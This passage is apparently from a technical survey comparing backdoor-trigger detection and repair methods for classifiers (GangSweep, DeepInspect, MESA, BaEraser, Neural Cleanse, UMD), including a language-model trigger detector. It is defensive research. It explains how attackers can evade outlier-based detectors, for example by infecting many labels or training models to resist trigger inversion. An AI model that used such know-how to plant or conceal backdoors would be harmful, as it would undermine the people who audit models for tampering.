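The explanation based on vanishing gradients also has a problem. Neural Cleanse's size penalty still pushes the mask to shrink after the trigger works, and its cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, whereas GangSweep's $L_{adv}$ does reach zero and then provides no gradient. The plots may reflect a real difference in how easily the two searches proceed, but they do not establish that a generator reaches a better minimum.

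### Turning perturbations into a verdict

GangSweep's decision rule starts with persistence, which measures whether a perturbation made for one image also works on others. The rule does not use the size of the perturbation. For each suspected target label, GangSweep selects random images from every other class and generates a perturbation for each image. It then adds each perturbation to other images from the same class and counts how often the model returns the target label. If no label has a persistence above 90%, GangSweep declares the model clean.

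If at least one label passes, GangSweep calculates two more measures from the model's logits, the raw scores that the final step converts into probabilities. With $\varphi(x)$ for the list of logits and $x'=x+G(x)$, they are

$$V=\operatorname{var}\big(\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\big),\qquad D=\max\varphi(x')-\max\varphi(x).$$

The shift distance $D$ is the model's highest logit after adding the perturbation minus its highest logit before. Suppose the highest logit for a clean stop sign is 12. A planted trigger might give the target label a logit of 30, so $D$ would be 18. A perturbation towards a clean label might only just move the image into that class, with a highest logit of 8, so $D$ would be −4. GangSweep's loss encourages this difference because it stops rewarding the generator once the target label has the highest logit. A planted trigger can raise the logit well past that point because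 the attacker trained the model to respond to it confidently. In an example from a clean traffic-sign model, every label had a negative shift distance.

The shift variance $V$ measures how much the change in the logits varies. The printed formula does not specify what the variance is taken over. Zhu and colleagues write that perturbations for clean labels produce more diverse outputs, which suggests that the variance is taken across images. Taking it across the logits of a single image would give the wrong result, since a trigger that raises one logit far above the rest would increase the variance.

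Zhu and colleagues expect an infected label to have a low $V$ and a high $D$. They convert both to scores, $Z_V$ and $Z_D$, with Neural Cleanse's median-based formula, but without taking the absolute value, and then average the two:

$$AI=\frac{Z_V+Z_D}{2}.$$

GangSweep flags a label if this combined anomaly index is above 2. As printed, the formula can miss infected labels, because a low variance gives a negative $Z_V$, which cancels part of the positive $Z_D$. For example, an infected label that scored −3 for variance and 5 for distance would have a combined index of 1 and would not be flagged. Reversing the sign of $Z_V$ raises the index to 4, and the implementation presumably does this.

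Zhu and colleagues tested each measure separately on three backdoored models:

| Model | Target label | Labels flagged by persistence | Distance score and labels flagged | Variance score and labels flagged | Combined index and labels flagged |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, one trigger | 1 | 1 | 8.10: 1, 7 | 1.37: none | 4.39: 1 |
| GTSRB, two triggers | 37 | 37 | 7.47: 37 | 2.09: 38 | 3.63: 37 |
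| CIFAR-10, four triggers | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 4.37: 4 | 1.48: none | 2.27: 4 |

Persistence identified the target label every time, but it also flagged three clean labels in the CIFAR-10 model. Perturbations towards those labels worked across images even though nobody had planted a trigger for them. Variance alone never identified the correct label.

Variance also appears to have added little to the combined index. The index is the average of the distance and variance scores, so the variance score equals twice the index minus the distance score. If the distance scores in the table belong to the target labels, their variance scores were about 0.7, −0.2 and 0.2. These are all close to zero, so the sign problem would have made little difference in these tests. The combined index was roughly half the distance score, so the distance score had to exceed about 4, rather than 2, for GangSweep to flag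 a label. This stricter threshold may be why the combined rule did not flag the clean label 7 in the ImageNet model.

### Clean and backdoored models

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models on five datasets. They planted the backdoors using BadNets with a 4×4 white square for MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the Trojan attack with a 60×60 square for VGG-Face, and hidden-trigger poisoning with a 30×30 patch for the ten-class ImageNet subset. They ran each test ten times and averaged the anomaly indices. They report that every backdoored model scored above 2 and every clean model below 2, although their chart of these results leaves out VGG-Face.

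The ImageNet result is the most informative because the attack was source-specific and the attacker's trigger succeeded only 76.8% of the time. GangSweep's persistence test still flagged the target label at its 90% threshold, so the recovered perturbations worked more reliably than the original trigger. Qiao and colleagues likewise found that many recovered patterns have a higher attack success rate than the original.

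The test includes only five pairs of models, too few to show how often GangSweep would wrongly flag a clean model. Averaging the ten runs also hides any single run that fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The same study reports that GangSweep detected larger and more translucent triggers than Neural Cleanse did. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retested GangSweep and found that it identified 99% of the infected classes in a BadNets attack on handwritten digits, but only 56% and 62% in two newer attacks on face recognition.

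### DeepInspect makes its own training data

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used a generator to detect backdoors a year before GangSweep. Its method is for a defender who has no clean images, whereas GangSweep needs a set of validation images. Zhu and colleagues used between 1,000 and 12,630 validation images, depending on the dataset.

DeepInspect starts by reconstructing substitute data from the suspect model, a technique known as model inversion. For each label $t$, it searches for an image $x$ that minimises

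$$c(x)=1-f(x;t)+\text{AuxInfo}(x),$$

where $f(x;t)$ is the probability that the model gives to $t$, and the optional last term adds any other constraints on the image. The results are inputs that the model confidently assigns to each class, though they may not look like natural photographs.

DeepInspect then trains a single conditional generator for all labels. The generator receives random noise $z$ and a target label $t$, and outputs a perturbation $G(z,t)$ to add to the reconstructed images. Because the generator does not take an image as input, each perturbation has to work on many images, whereas GangSweep checks for this only after training. Changing the noise can produce different candidates for the same label.

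The loss has three terms. One is the cross-entropy for the target label, and another penalises the perturbation's L1 norm only when it exceeds a limit that the defender chooses. Chen and colleagues describe the third as a standard GAN loss, which should make altered images indistinguishable from the originals. But their "fixed discriminator" is the suspect model, a classifier with no output for whether an image is genuine, so the name "GAN" is as loose here as it is for GangSweep. They weight the terms so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time.

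The decision rule depends on size, as in Neural Cleanse, but estimates the normal spread only from labels whose perturbations are smaller than the median. This helps when the larger perturbations vary widely. Suppose a ten-label model gives these sizes:

$$12,\ 48,\ 50,\ 52,\ 55,\ 57,\ 80,\ 100,\ 120,\ 140.$$

The median is 56. The median distance from it across all ten labels is 16, so Neural Cleanse's test gives the smallest perturbation an anomaly index of about 1.9 and misses it. The median distance across only the five labels below the median is 6, which raises the index to about 4.9. DeepInspect flags a label if this second index is above 2.

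Chen and colleagues tested two BadNets models and three models with Trojan-attack backdoors, including one with 1,000 labels. The backdoored models scored between 3.15 and 6.91 on average, and all the clean ones scored below 2. On traffic signs, DeepInspect detected square triggers of every size they tried, while Neural Cleanse missed three of the sizes. Chen and colleagues also planted backdoors in MNIST models that sent each triggered image to a random label from a set. DeepInspect detected these backdoors for sets of three and five labels but not seven, and Neural Cleanse missed them for all three set sizes.

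In these comparisons, Chen and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the same reconstructed images as DeepInspect. This is a fair comparison for a defender who has no data, but it removes Neural Cleanse's normal advantage of having clean images. With clean images, the two methods performed about equally well.

An independent evaluation in *TrojanZoo* (2020) was much less favourable. It covered eight attacks, with ten backdoored models for each. DeepInspect's average anomaly index was between 0.01 and 0.76, well below the threshold of 2 for every attack, while Neural Cleanse exceeded the threshold for six of them. DeepInspect seems able to find small triggers, since its recovered masks for BadNets had an average size of 9.65, close to the original's 9. It probably failed because its perturbations for clean labels were similar in size, leaving no outlier to detect. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures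 on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, attributes DeepInspect's weaker detection to its lack of access to training data.

Chen and colleagues also describe DeepInspect as a black-box method that needs only the model's confidence scores. But both model inversion and generator training use gradient descent, which requires knowing how a small change to the input would change the model's output. A defender with the weights can calculate this directly. Without the weights, the defender would have to estimate it from many queries, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how.

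*DISTIL* (2025) also needs no clean data, but it uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through many small steps. The suspect classifier guides these steps towards inputs that could contain a trigger. This narrows the search from all possible pixel arrays without assuming much about the trigger's appearance. *DISTIL* presents the narrower search as a response to a general weakness of earlier trigger inversion methods, which give no assurance that a recovered trigger is more than an adversarial perturbation.

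## How does MESA recover a whole distribution of triggers?

Qiao and colleagues designed MESA, the max-entropy staircase approximator, after their repeated searches for one 3×3 trigger returned many different patterns that worked. A 3×3 pattern has nine pixels with three colour values each, so every candidate is a point in a 27-dimensional space.

"Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling", the paper that introduced MESA, attributes the range of working triggers to generalisation. The poisoned training data repeats a single pattern many times, but the network also learns to respond to related patterns, much as it learns to recognise cars that were not in its training set.

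MESA tries to recover the whole distribution of valid triggers so that the defender can retrain the network on a set of triggers that includes the attacker's.

*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes another way to find working triggers that differ from the attacker's. The researchers built several triggers for backdoored classifiers without knowing the original trigger or having the training data. They computed adversarial examples for a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person then made triggers by cropping parts of the resulting images or picking out their colours. They report that this was more efficient and scaled better than earlier work on modelling trigger distributions.

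### Why an ordinary GAN cannot learn the distribution

A GAN's discriminator needs samples from the distribution the generator has to learn. Here, those samples would be triggers that activate the backdoor, and the defender has none. Even the attacker has only one and does not know which other patterns work.

The defender can, however, test a candidate trigger $x$ by pasting it onto clean images and running the model, which gives its attack success rate, $F(x)$. Trying patterns at random and keeping the ones that work is hopeless, because there are $10^{27}$ patterns even with ten levels for each colour value. Qiao and colleagues also rule out Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a distribution through a long series of random steps, because the space has too many dimensions.

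MESA instead uses $F$ to train a generator. GangSweep took a similar approach a year later, training its generators against the suspect model. If the loss rewards only success, the generator can turn every noise input into the same working trigger, so MESA also rewards variety, measured as entropy.

### Measuring variety

The entropy of a random variable $X$ measures how unpredictable it is:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

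A generator's entropy is 0 if it always outputs the same trigger, and $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ if it outputs four different triggers equally often. For a fixed set of possible triggers, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, so maximising it spreads the generator's output evenly over the set.

This formula requires the probability of every output, but a generator provides only samples, and estimating the probabilities from samples is very difficult in 27 dimensions. MESA gets around this by using mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

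$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z).$$

Let $Z$ be the generator's input noise and $X=G(Z)$ the trigger it outputs. The generator adds no randomness, so the noise determines the trigger exactly. The conditional entropy $H(X\mid Z)$ is therefore zero, and the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ equals the entropy of the triggers, $H(X)$.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, had introduced a way to estimate mutual information with a neural network, known as MINE. It relies on a lower bound:

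$$I(X;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[T(X,Z)\big]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T(X,Z)}\big].$$

Here $T$ is a "statistics network" that takes a trigger and some noise and outputs a score. The first average is over matched pairs, where the noise produced the trigger, and the second is over mismatched pairs, where the noise is drawn independently of the trigger. The bound holds for any $T$, and training $T$ to score matched pairs higher than mismatched ones brings the bound closer to the true value.

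Suppose the noise has four equally likely values and the generator turns each into a different trigger. Let $T$ give a score of 3 if the noise and the trigger match and 0 if they do not. An independent draw of noise still matches by chance a quarter of the time, so the bound is

$$3-\ln\big(\tfrac14 e^3+\tfrac34\big)\approx 1.25,$$

a little below the true value of 1.39. A better $T$ would close the gap. If the generator turned all four noise values into the same trigger, matched and mismatched pairs would look alike, and no $T$ could raise the bound above zero.

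Belghazi and colleagues used this estimate to make GANs' outputs more varied. In one test, a GAN generated images of three random digits, which come in 1,000 combinations. With the mutual information term it produced all 1,000, while a standard GAN design produced only 99. However, their GAN had a discriminator that learned from real images, while MESA has no real triggers to learn from.

Replacing mutual information with entropy is exact only for discrete variables. Colours vary continuously, and differential entropy, the continuous version of entropy, is minus infinity for a variable with only one possible value. Qiao and colleagues nevertheless set $H(X\mid Z)$ to zero. Strictly speaking, the mutual information between the noise and a continuous trigger is infinite.

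In practice MINE returns a finite estimate, which can be far too low. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a reliable lower bound calculated from $N$ samples cannot exceed the order of $\ln N$. If each of the 27 colour values had 256 levels, the entropy could be as high as $27\ln 256\approx 150$, but with a million samples $\ln N$ is only about 14. The estimate can still push a generator towards more varied triggers, but it does not reliably measure their entropy.

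### Building the distribution in steps

Maximising entropy produces an even spread, but the valid trigger distribution gives more weight to triggers that work better. Qiao and colleagues assume that a trigger's success rate is $F(x)=g(f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is its density in this distribution and $g$ is strictly increasing. MESA approximates the distribution by combining several even ones.

MESA sets $N$ thresholds, $\beta_i=i/N$, and trains a separate generator for each. Generator $G_i$ must produce triggers with a success rate above $\beta_i$ while maximising the entropy of its output. If training succeeds, it samples evenly from all triggers above the threshold. The set of triggers above each threshold contains the sets for all higher thresholds, so the most effective triggers belong to every set and appear more often when MESA combines the generators.

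For example, suppose a trigger is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 with success rate $F(x)=x$, and MESA uses four levels.

| Threshold | Region above it | Length of region | Density of generator's output |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1.00 | None | 0 | No generator |

MESA reconstructs $F$ at a point by multiplying each generator's density there by the length of its region, adding the products and dividing by the number of levels. Within its region, each generator's density is 1 divided by the region's length, and elsewhere it is 0, so each product is 1 or 0. The sum is therefore the number of thresholds that the trigger's success rate exceeds.

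At $x=0.6$, the success rate exceeds the first two thresholds, so the estimate is $2/4=0.5$. This is within one step (0.25) of the true value of 0.6. With 100 levels, the estimate would be 0.59.

With 27 colour values, each region has a volume instead of a length. MESA's theory obtains this volume from the entropy. A uniform distribution over a region of volume $V$ has a differential entropy of $h=\ln V$, so $V=e^h$. The weight of each generator in the mixture is

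$$\gamma_i\;\propto\;\frac{e^{h(G_i(Z))}}{g'\big(g^{-1}(\beta_i)\big)}.$$

The denominator is the slope of $g$ at the threshold, and it matters only if the density is not proportional to the success rate. To produce a trigger, MESA picks a generator at random according to these weights and gives it fresh noise. In the one-dimensional example, with density proportional to success rate, the three generators would have weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

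Qiao and colleagues prove that this mixture approaches $f$ as the number of levels grows, provided each generator has reached maximum entropy and stays inside its region. They do not prove that training will meet these conditions.

### How the working version differs from the theory

The defender does not know where each region's boundary lies, so the working version replaces the strict limit with a penalty. The loss for generator $G_i$ is

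$$L=\max\big(0,\;\beta_i-F(G_i(z))\big)-\alpha\,\hat I,$$

where $\hat I$ is MINE's estimate of the mutual information between the noise and the triggers. With a threshold of 0.8, a trigger that scores 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.2, while triggers that score 0.85 and 0.99 both incur none. Above the threshold, only the second term has any effect, so the generator spreads over all the triggers that work well enough instead of settling on the best one.

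The generator is a small network that turns 64 random numbers into the 27 colour values of a trigger. At each training step, MESA generates a batch of triggers, pastes them onto clean images and runs the suspect model on the results. It also gives the triggers to the statistics network, along with the random numbers that produced them and an independent batch of random numbers. It then adjusts the generator and the statistics network, but not the suspect model.

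The weight $\alpha$ controls the balance between success and variety. The penalty is at most the threshold, which is at most 1, so at $\alpha=10$ a 0.1 increase in estimated entropy can offset the penalty for a trigger that fails completely. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, $\alpha=10$ spread the triggers widely but gave them a low average success rate, while $\alpha=0$ concentrated them on a few points. They used $\alpha=0.1$ in the main experiments.

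The true success rate counts images, so it changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. MESA therefore uses the model's softmax probability for the target label as $F$. If a trigger gives the target label a probability of 45% on every image, and no other label more than 30%, its success rate is 100% but $F$ is only 0.45.

The theorem also requires many evenly spaced thresholds, but Qiao and colleagues chose only three by hand (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9). The generators with lower thresholds produced wider ranges of triggers, which mostly covered the ranges produced at higher thresholds, as the theory requires. But with so few thresholds, the mixture only roughly approximates the distribution, and it gives no weight to triggers that score below 0.5.

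Finally, the working version uses either a single generator or an equal mixture of all three, rather than weighting them as the theory prescribes. In the one-dimensional example, equal weights would raise the share of triggers with a success rate above 0.75 from 50% to 61%.

Qiao and colleagues say that a practical defence does not need to reconstruct the distribution accurately, and that equal weights may even be better for repairing a model. If raising the threshold halves the width of the region in each of the 27 dimensions, its volume falls by a factor of $2^{27}$, about 134 million, and a mixture with the theoretical weights would almost never include triggers from it. Equal weights keep these strong triggers in the mixture.

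### Fifty-one triggers

In the main experiment, Qiao and colleagues tried to cover every black-and-white 3×3 trigger. There are $2^9=512$ of these, but 51 remain after removing rotated, mirrored or colour-inverted versions of others. The researchers planted each of these 51 in its own copy of a ResNet-18 model that classified CIFAR-10 images with 95% accuracy, poisoning 1% of the training images and putting the trigger at a random position in each. The original triggers had success rates between 92.3% and 99.8%.

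The MESA experiments searched for the target label by running the method on each of the ten labels, using the trigger's true size and placement rule. MESA fixes the trigger size and looks for a label whose candidates succeed unusually often, whereas Neural Cleanse makes every candidate succeed and then looks for an unusually small one.

The recovered triggers had an average success rate above 94.3% for the true target label in all 51 models, and below 5.8% for every other label. Any decision threshold between those two values would therefore identify the target label in these models. The search unsurprisingly found no effective triggers for the clean labels, since a 3×3 patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image.

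However, all 51 models had the same target label, and the experiment included no models without a backdoor. Sun and colleagues later retested MESA for *Isolate Trigger*, using a version optimised with a later method, BaEraser. This version was often worse at detection than Neural Cleanse and GangSweep, and always slower.

Qiao and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors. They retrained each model for ten epochs, or passes through the clean images, pasting triggers from MESA onto 1% of the images. Unlike the attacker, they kept the correct labels, which teaches the network to ignore the triggers. The retraining did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

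With a threshold of 0.9, retraining cut the original triggers' success rate to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Retraining on the original trigger, which a real defender would not have, gave an average of 2.4%. Retraining on a single recovered trigger worked about as well for some of the original triggers, but the results for others varied greatly from run to run. In the worst run, the original trigger still succeeded more than 51% of the time.

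This baseline is much simpler than Neural Cleanse. It starts from a random 3×3 pattern and adjusts the colours by gradient descent, with no mask and no penalty on size. Comparing MESA with this baseline therefore tests whether retraining on many triggers is better than retraining on one, but it does not show how MESA compares with the full Neural Cleanse.

The worst cases are not directly comparable either. Qiao and colleagues ran the baseline ten times for each of the 51 triggers but do not mention repeating MESA, and the worst of 510 runs will tend to be worse than the worst of 51. The baseline search also ran for 5 epochs, compared with 50 for MESA. These differences may explain some of the gap, but the baseline's results also vary widely on the same model, which is a problem for a defender who has to rely on one run.

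The recovered distributions help explain this variation. A model with a checkerboard trigger responded to the checkerboard, its colour-inverted version and a range of patterns in between. A search for a single trigger could end at any of these, and retraining on that trigger might not affect the others. In the examples Qiao and colleagues plotted, the baseline's trigger looked little like the original.

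The threshold of 0.9 was the best of the three, but only someone with the original trigger could have known this. The choice made little difference. Retraining reduced the success rate of all 51 triggers to below 9.1% with every threshold and with the equal mixture. The mixture did not consistently beat the individual generators, and Qiao and colleagues recommend it mainly because the defender then doesn't need to choose a threshold.

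They also tested ten triggers with random colours on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, where they varied the target label as well. The average attack success rate after retraining was about 2%, slightly lower than for the black-and-white triggers.

### BaEraser changes how the backdoor is removed

*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) keeps MESA's search but replaces the retraining with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Its method, BaEraser, runs the search for every label and keeps the triggers whose success rate exceeds a threshold.

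MESA's retraining rewards the network for giving triggered images their correct labels. BaEraser instead penalises it for giving them the target label. If $x$ is a clean image with correct label $y$, and $x'$ is an image with a recovered trigger for label $t$, the loss is

$$L=a\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)-\ell\big(f(x'),t\big)\Big]+b\sum_k\omega_k\,\lvert\theta_k-\theta_{0,k}\rvert.$$

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the target label less likely on triggered images. This process, called gradient ascent, has no natural stopping point, because the cross-entropy $\ell(f(x'),t)$ can grow without limit. Without a constraint, it would damage the rest of what the network has learned.

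The other two terms counteract this. The first preserves accuracy on clean images. The last penalises the difference between each of the network's weights, $\theta_k$, and its original value, $\theta_{0,k}$. The factor $\omega_k$ is larger for weights that affect the clean loss more, so the last term penalises changes to them more heavily.

Liu and colleagues compared BaEraser with MESA's combination of trigger recovery and retraining. They tested both against BadNets, the Trojan attack and IMC, a newer attack that combines poisoning with techniques for making adversarial examples. The results below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over triggers of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels.

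| Attack | Accuracy before repair | Attack success after retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Attack success after BaEraser | Accuracy after BaEraser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 83.4% | 9.9% | 78.6% | 6.1% | 79.4% |
| Trojan | 84.0% | 57.9% | 66.3% | 7.7% | 72.9% |
| IMC | 84.4% | 68.7% | 68.4% | 10.8% | 71.9% |

Retraining worked fairly well against BadNets, the kind of attack Qiao and colleagues had studied, but left most of the effect of the other two attacks in place. BaEraser removed much more of that effect. Since BaEraser uses MESA's search, the search must have found triggers good enough to remove the backdoor, so the weakness was probably in the retraining.

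Liu and colleagues ran the competing method with its recommended settings but gave it only about 2,500 clean images, whereas its developers had used 8,000 in their 2019 experiment. The smaller dataset may be one reason why retraining reduced accuracy here but not in the earlier tests, so the comparison calls for some caution.

BaEraser also considerably reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues report an average loss of less than five percentage points across four datasets, but this average includes handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where the loss was under one point. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 74.7%.

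The defender can trade accuracy against attack success by adjusting the penalty on weight changes. For one Trojan backdoor on CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty reduced the attack success rate to about 4% but lowered accuracy by 21 points. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 8.5 points but left the success rate at 30%.

### Is the original trigger the right test?

Both studies judge a repair by whether the attacker's original trigger still works. Abad and colleagues question this test. They gave the defender the exact original trigger and fine-tuned the model on triggered images with correct labels. For most attacks, the trigger's success rate fell almost to chance, which would count as an excellent result in the MESA experiments. But other changes to the input often still made the model predict the target label.

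To find these changes, Abad and colleagues measured how the original trigger shifts the network's internal activations on average. They then searched for small pixel changes that raise the target label's probability and shift the activations in the same direction. Fine-tuning on these alternative triggers did not solve the problem either. In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, a new search after fine-tuning found changes that succeeded 97% of the time while changing no colour value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale.

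Unlike MESA, this search computes a new alternative trigger for every image. Ordinary adversarial examples are also computed for each image, and they fool even models without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested their clean models with the original trigger but not with these per-image changes, so it is unclear how much of the 97% depends on the backdoor.

The results therefore do not show that another fixed patch would survive MESA's retraining. The 2019 experiment does not rule this out either, because Qiao and colleagues tested only the original trigger on the retrained models and did not run MESA on them again.

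## What does each method assume about the attacker and need from the defender?

Qiao and colleagues gave MESA the trigger's true size and placement rule, which a defender would not normally know. Neural Cleanse and GangSweep do not need this information, but both rely on the attacker having left most labels clean. The table compares the three methods as their developers described and tested them in 2019 and 2020.

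| | Neural Cleanse | GangSweep | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | Much smaller than the changes that clean labels need | No set limit, though the search penalises large changes | Defender knows the approximate size |
| Trigger position and form | Unknown; one patch that works on all images | Unknown; a pattern that still works when copied to other images | Known shape and placement rule, unknown colours |
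| Triggers for one label | One per search | Several | One planted trigger and the patterns related to it |
| Infected labels | A minority | A minority | Any number in principle; tested with one |
| Must the backdoor work on all classes? | Yes, unless the defender searches label pairs | Not in the one case tested | Yes |
| Access to weights | Required | Required | Required |
| Clean images used | 325 to 32,075 in the tests without training data | 1,000 to 12,630 | 8,000 |

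### What the defender has to know about the trigger

Zhu and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse relies heavily on prior knowledge of the trigger. The criticism is fair for its decision rule, which works only if the trigger is small, but not for its search, which starts with no information about the trigger's position, shape or colours. Wang and colleagues explain that larger triggers are detectable in models with more labels, because clean labels tend to need larger masks in those models.

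GangSweep allows for a wider range of attackers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might plant several triggers to make success more likely, or split a large trigger into small pieces spread over the image to avoid notice. Several attackers might also add their own triggers as a model moves from one user to another. GangSweep mainly requires that the trigger pass the persistence test, which a trigger that changes with every image may fail.

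MESA needs the most information from the defender. Its generator cannot produce a trigger larger than a 3×3 patch, and Qiao and colleagues pasted these patches at random positions, as the attack did. If an attacker trained the network to respond only to a patch in one corner, a defender testing candidates at random positions could reject the correct pattern.

If the defender guesses too small a size, the search area may leave out pixels that the network needs, although Neural Cleanse's result on PubFig suggests that part of a trigger can be enough. If the guess is too large, the generator may find patches that show real features of a clean class, and MESA has no size penalty to prevent this. The experiments always used the correct size, so it is unclear how accurate the guess has to be.

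Qiao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose addressing them with a convolutional generator, a type of network suited to images. It could produce larger patterns and output a transparency value for each pixel, much like Neural Cleanse's mask. The defender would then only need to know the trigger's maximum size.

### When the attacker infects many labels

Wang and colleagues assume that most labels are clean because an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to plant many backdoors in one model. Their tests weaken this argument. They planted a separate trigger for each infected label, and found that the MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models could learn one for every label without losing accuracy on clean images. In the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels, the average attack success rate fell noticeably once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected. Extra backdoors also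 make each one harder to detect, so an attacker who knows about the outlier test has a reason to add them.

The ten-label example used earlier to explain the anomaly index shows why. With one infected label, its mask of 12 had an index of 4.9. Suppose the attacker infects three more labels, so that the sizes become

$$12,\ 13,\ 14,\ 15,\ 55,\ 57,\ 60,\ 62,\ 65,\ 70.$$

The median is still 56, but the median absolute deviation rises from 6 to 11.5, and the smallest mask's index falls to 2.6. If a fifth label is also infected, and its mask is 16 instead of 55, the median drops to 36.5, halfway between the two groups. The index falls to 0.7, and the detector classifies the model as clean.

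In the 2019 experiments, the test failed before half the labels were infected. On GTSRB, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels (19%) were infected. It worked with up to 3 of 10 labels infected on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face, which is 29% to 37% of the labels.

The trigger search still worked when the outlier test failed. On GTSRB, it recovered a trigger resembling the original for every infected label, and the infected labels all had smaller masks than the clean ones. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers, or repair every label without first deciding which are infected. When they infected all 43 labels and retrained the model on all the recovered triggers, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

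GangSweep has the same weakness in principle, because it also measures each label's distance from the median. If most labels were infected, a large shift in the logits would be normal for that model. All the backdoored models in its 2020 evaluation had a single target label, so there is no evidence of how many infected labels it can handle.

MESA judges each label separately by checking whether the success rate of the recovered triggers exceeds a fixed threshold, so it could in principle detect a model in which every label is infected. But a fixed threshold is only safe if clean labels have no effective triggers of the size that MESA searches, so the defender needs to know that size.

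Recent detectors still use the other classes for comparison. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which searches for triggers in language models, gives each class a score and sets aside the most suspicious one. It uses the remaining scores to estimate the distribution $G$ for clean classes. If the highest score is $\mu$ and there are $K$ classes, the p-value is

$$1-G(\mu)^{K-1}.$$

This p-value is the probability that at least one of $K-1$ clean classes would score above $\mu$ by chance. The detector flags the model if the p-value is below a limit such as 0.05. Unlike Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2, this rule accounts for the number of classes. For example, if only 1% of clean classes would score above $\mu$, the p-value in a ten-class model is about 0.09, which is too high to flag the model at the 0.05 limit. However, the rule sets aside only one class, so other infected classes would distort the estimate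 of $G$.

When a model has too few classes to estimate a distribution, *CSO-LLM* compares the highest score with a fixed threshold. To make this workable, its search penalises candidates that use the ordinary features of the suspected target class, so clean classes rarely reach high scores.

### Backdoors that work only on some classes

Neural Cleanse requires each candidate trigger to make the model assign the suspected label to more than 99% of the clean images. A source-specific trigger cannot do this because it works only on images from certain classes, so the search has to enlarge the mask until it works on the other classes too. The infected label may then no longer have an unusually small mask.

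Wang and colleagues' solution is to search each pair of source and target labels separately, using only images from the source class. They tested this on an MNIST model with a backdoor for one pair, and both detection and repair worked. They left a fuller evaluation for later. A complete search would take a lot of computation, since the 43-label traffic-sign model has 1,806 pairs.

Searching pairs can also raise false alarms when the defender runs an outlier test on the pairs' trigger sizes. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, point out that a small change can sometimes make a clean model classify one class as another, even if no small change works on every class.

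Their method, UMD, looks for pairs that share a trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a CIFAR-10 model so that one trigger turns cats into dogs and trucks into ships. UMD recovers a trigger from cat images with "dog" as the target, adds it to pictures of trucks, and measures how many the model labels as ships. For two pairs $i$ and $j$, this transferability is

$$T_{ij}=\Pr\big[f(\delta_i(x))=t_j\;\big|\;x\text{ belongs to class }s_j\big],$$

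where $\delta_i$ applies the trigger recovered for pair $i$, and $s_j$ and $t_j$ are the source and target of pair $j$. If the attacker planted both pairs with the same trigger, $T_{ij}$ should be high. A small change that happens to turn frogs into birds is unlikely to turn trucks into ships as well.

Xiang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a trigger recovered for one of the attacker's pairs transfers to the attacker's other pairs at least as well as to unrelated pairs. UMD therefore selects a group of pairs whose triggers transfer to one another, combines their trigger sizes, and tests whether the result is abnormally small.

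UMD also covers all-to-all attacks, which violate two of Neural Cleanse's assumptions. Every label is a target, so there is no clean majority, and the trigger sends only one class to each target. Averaged over a range of source and target assignments, UMD's detection accuracy beat that of the best competing detectors by 17% on CIFAR-10, 4% on GTSRB and 8% on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Some of those competitors had the advantage of example models for setting their thresholds.

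GangSweep can sometimes detect a source-specific backdoor without searching pairs of source and target classes. It trains one generator for each target label but measures persistence separately for each source class, so a trigger that works on only one class can still pass the persistence test. The source-specific ImageNet backdoor passed this way, but one model is weak evidence that this works in general.

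MESA would probably miss such a backdoor. It averages a trigger's success over images from all classes, so a trigger that works on one source class out of ten would succeed on only about a tenth of the images, which is below the lowest threshold Qiao and colleagues used, 0.5. MESA could search each source class separately, but Qiao and colleagues did not test this.

### Weights and clean images

All three methods calculate gradients through the suspect model, so the defender needs its weights. The same is true of *CLIP-Inspector*, the 2026 detector for models that match images with text. Even with the weights, the defender may fail, because attackers can train models to resist gradient-based trigger inversion, as shown in work that Reese and colleagues describe.

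The need for clean images is more disputed. Wang and colleagues showed that Neural Cleanse's detection tests worked as well with held-out test images as with the original training data. A year later, Zhu and colleagues still said that Neural Cleanse depends on the training data, and presented GangSweep's use of a small validation set as an advantage.

The number of images in each experiment does not support the claim either.

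| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, half the test set | GangSweep | MESA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 10,000 | – |
| GTSRB | 6,315 | 12,630 | – |
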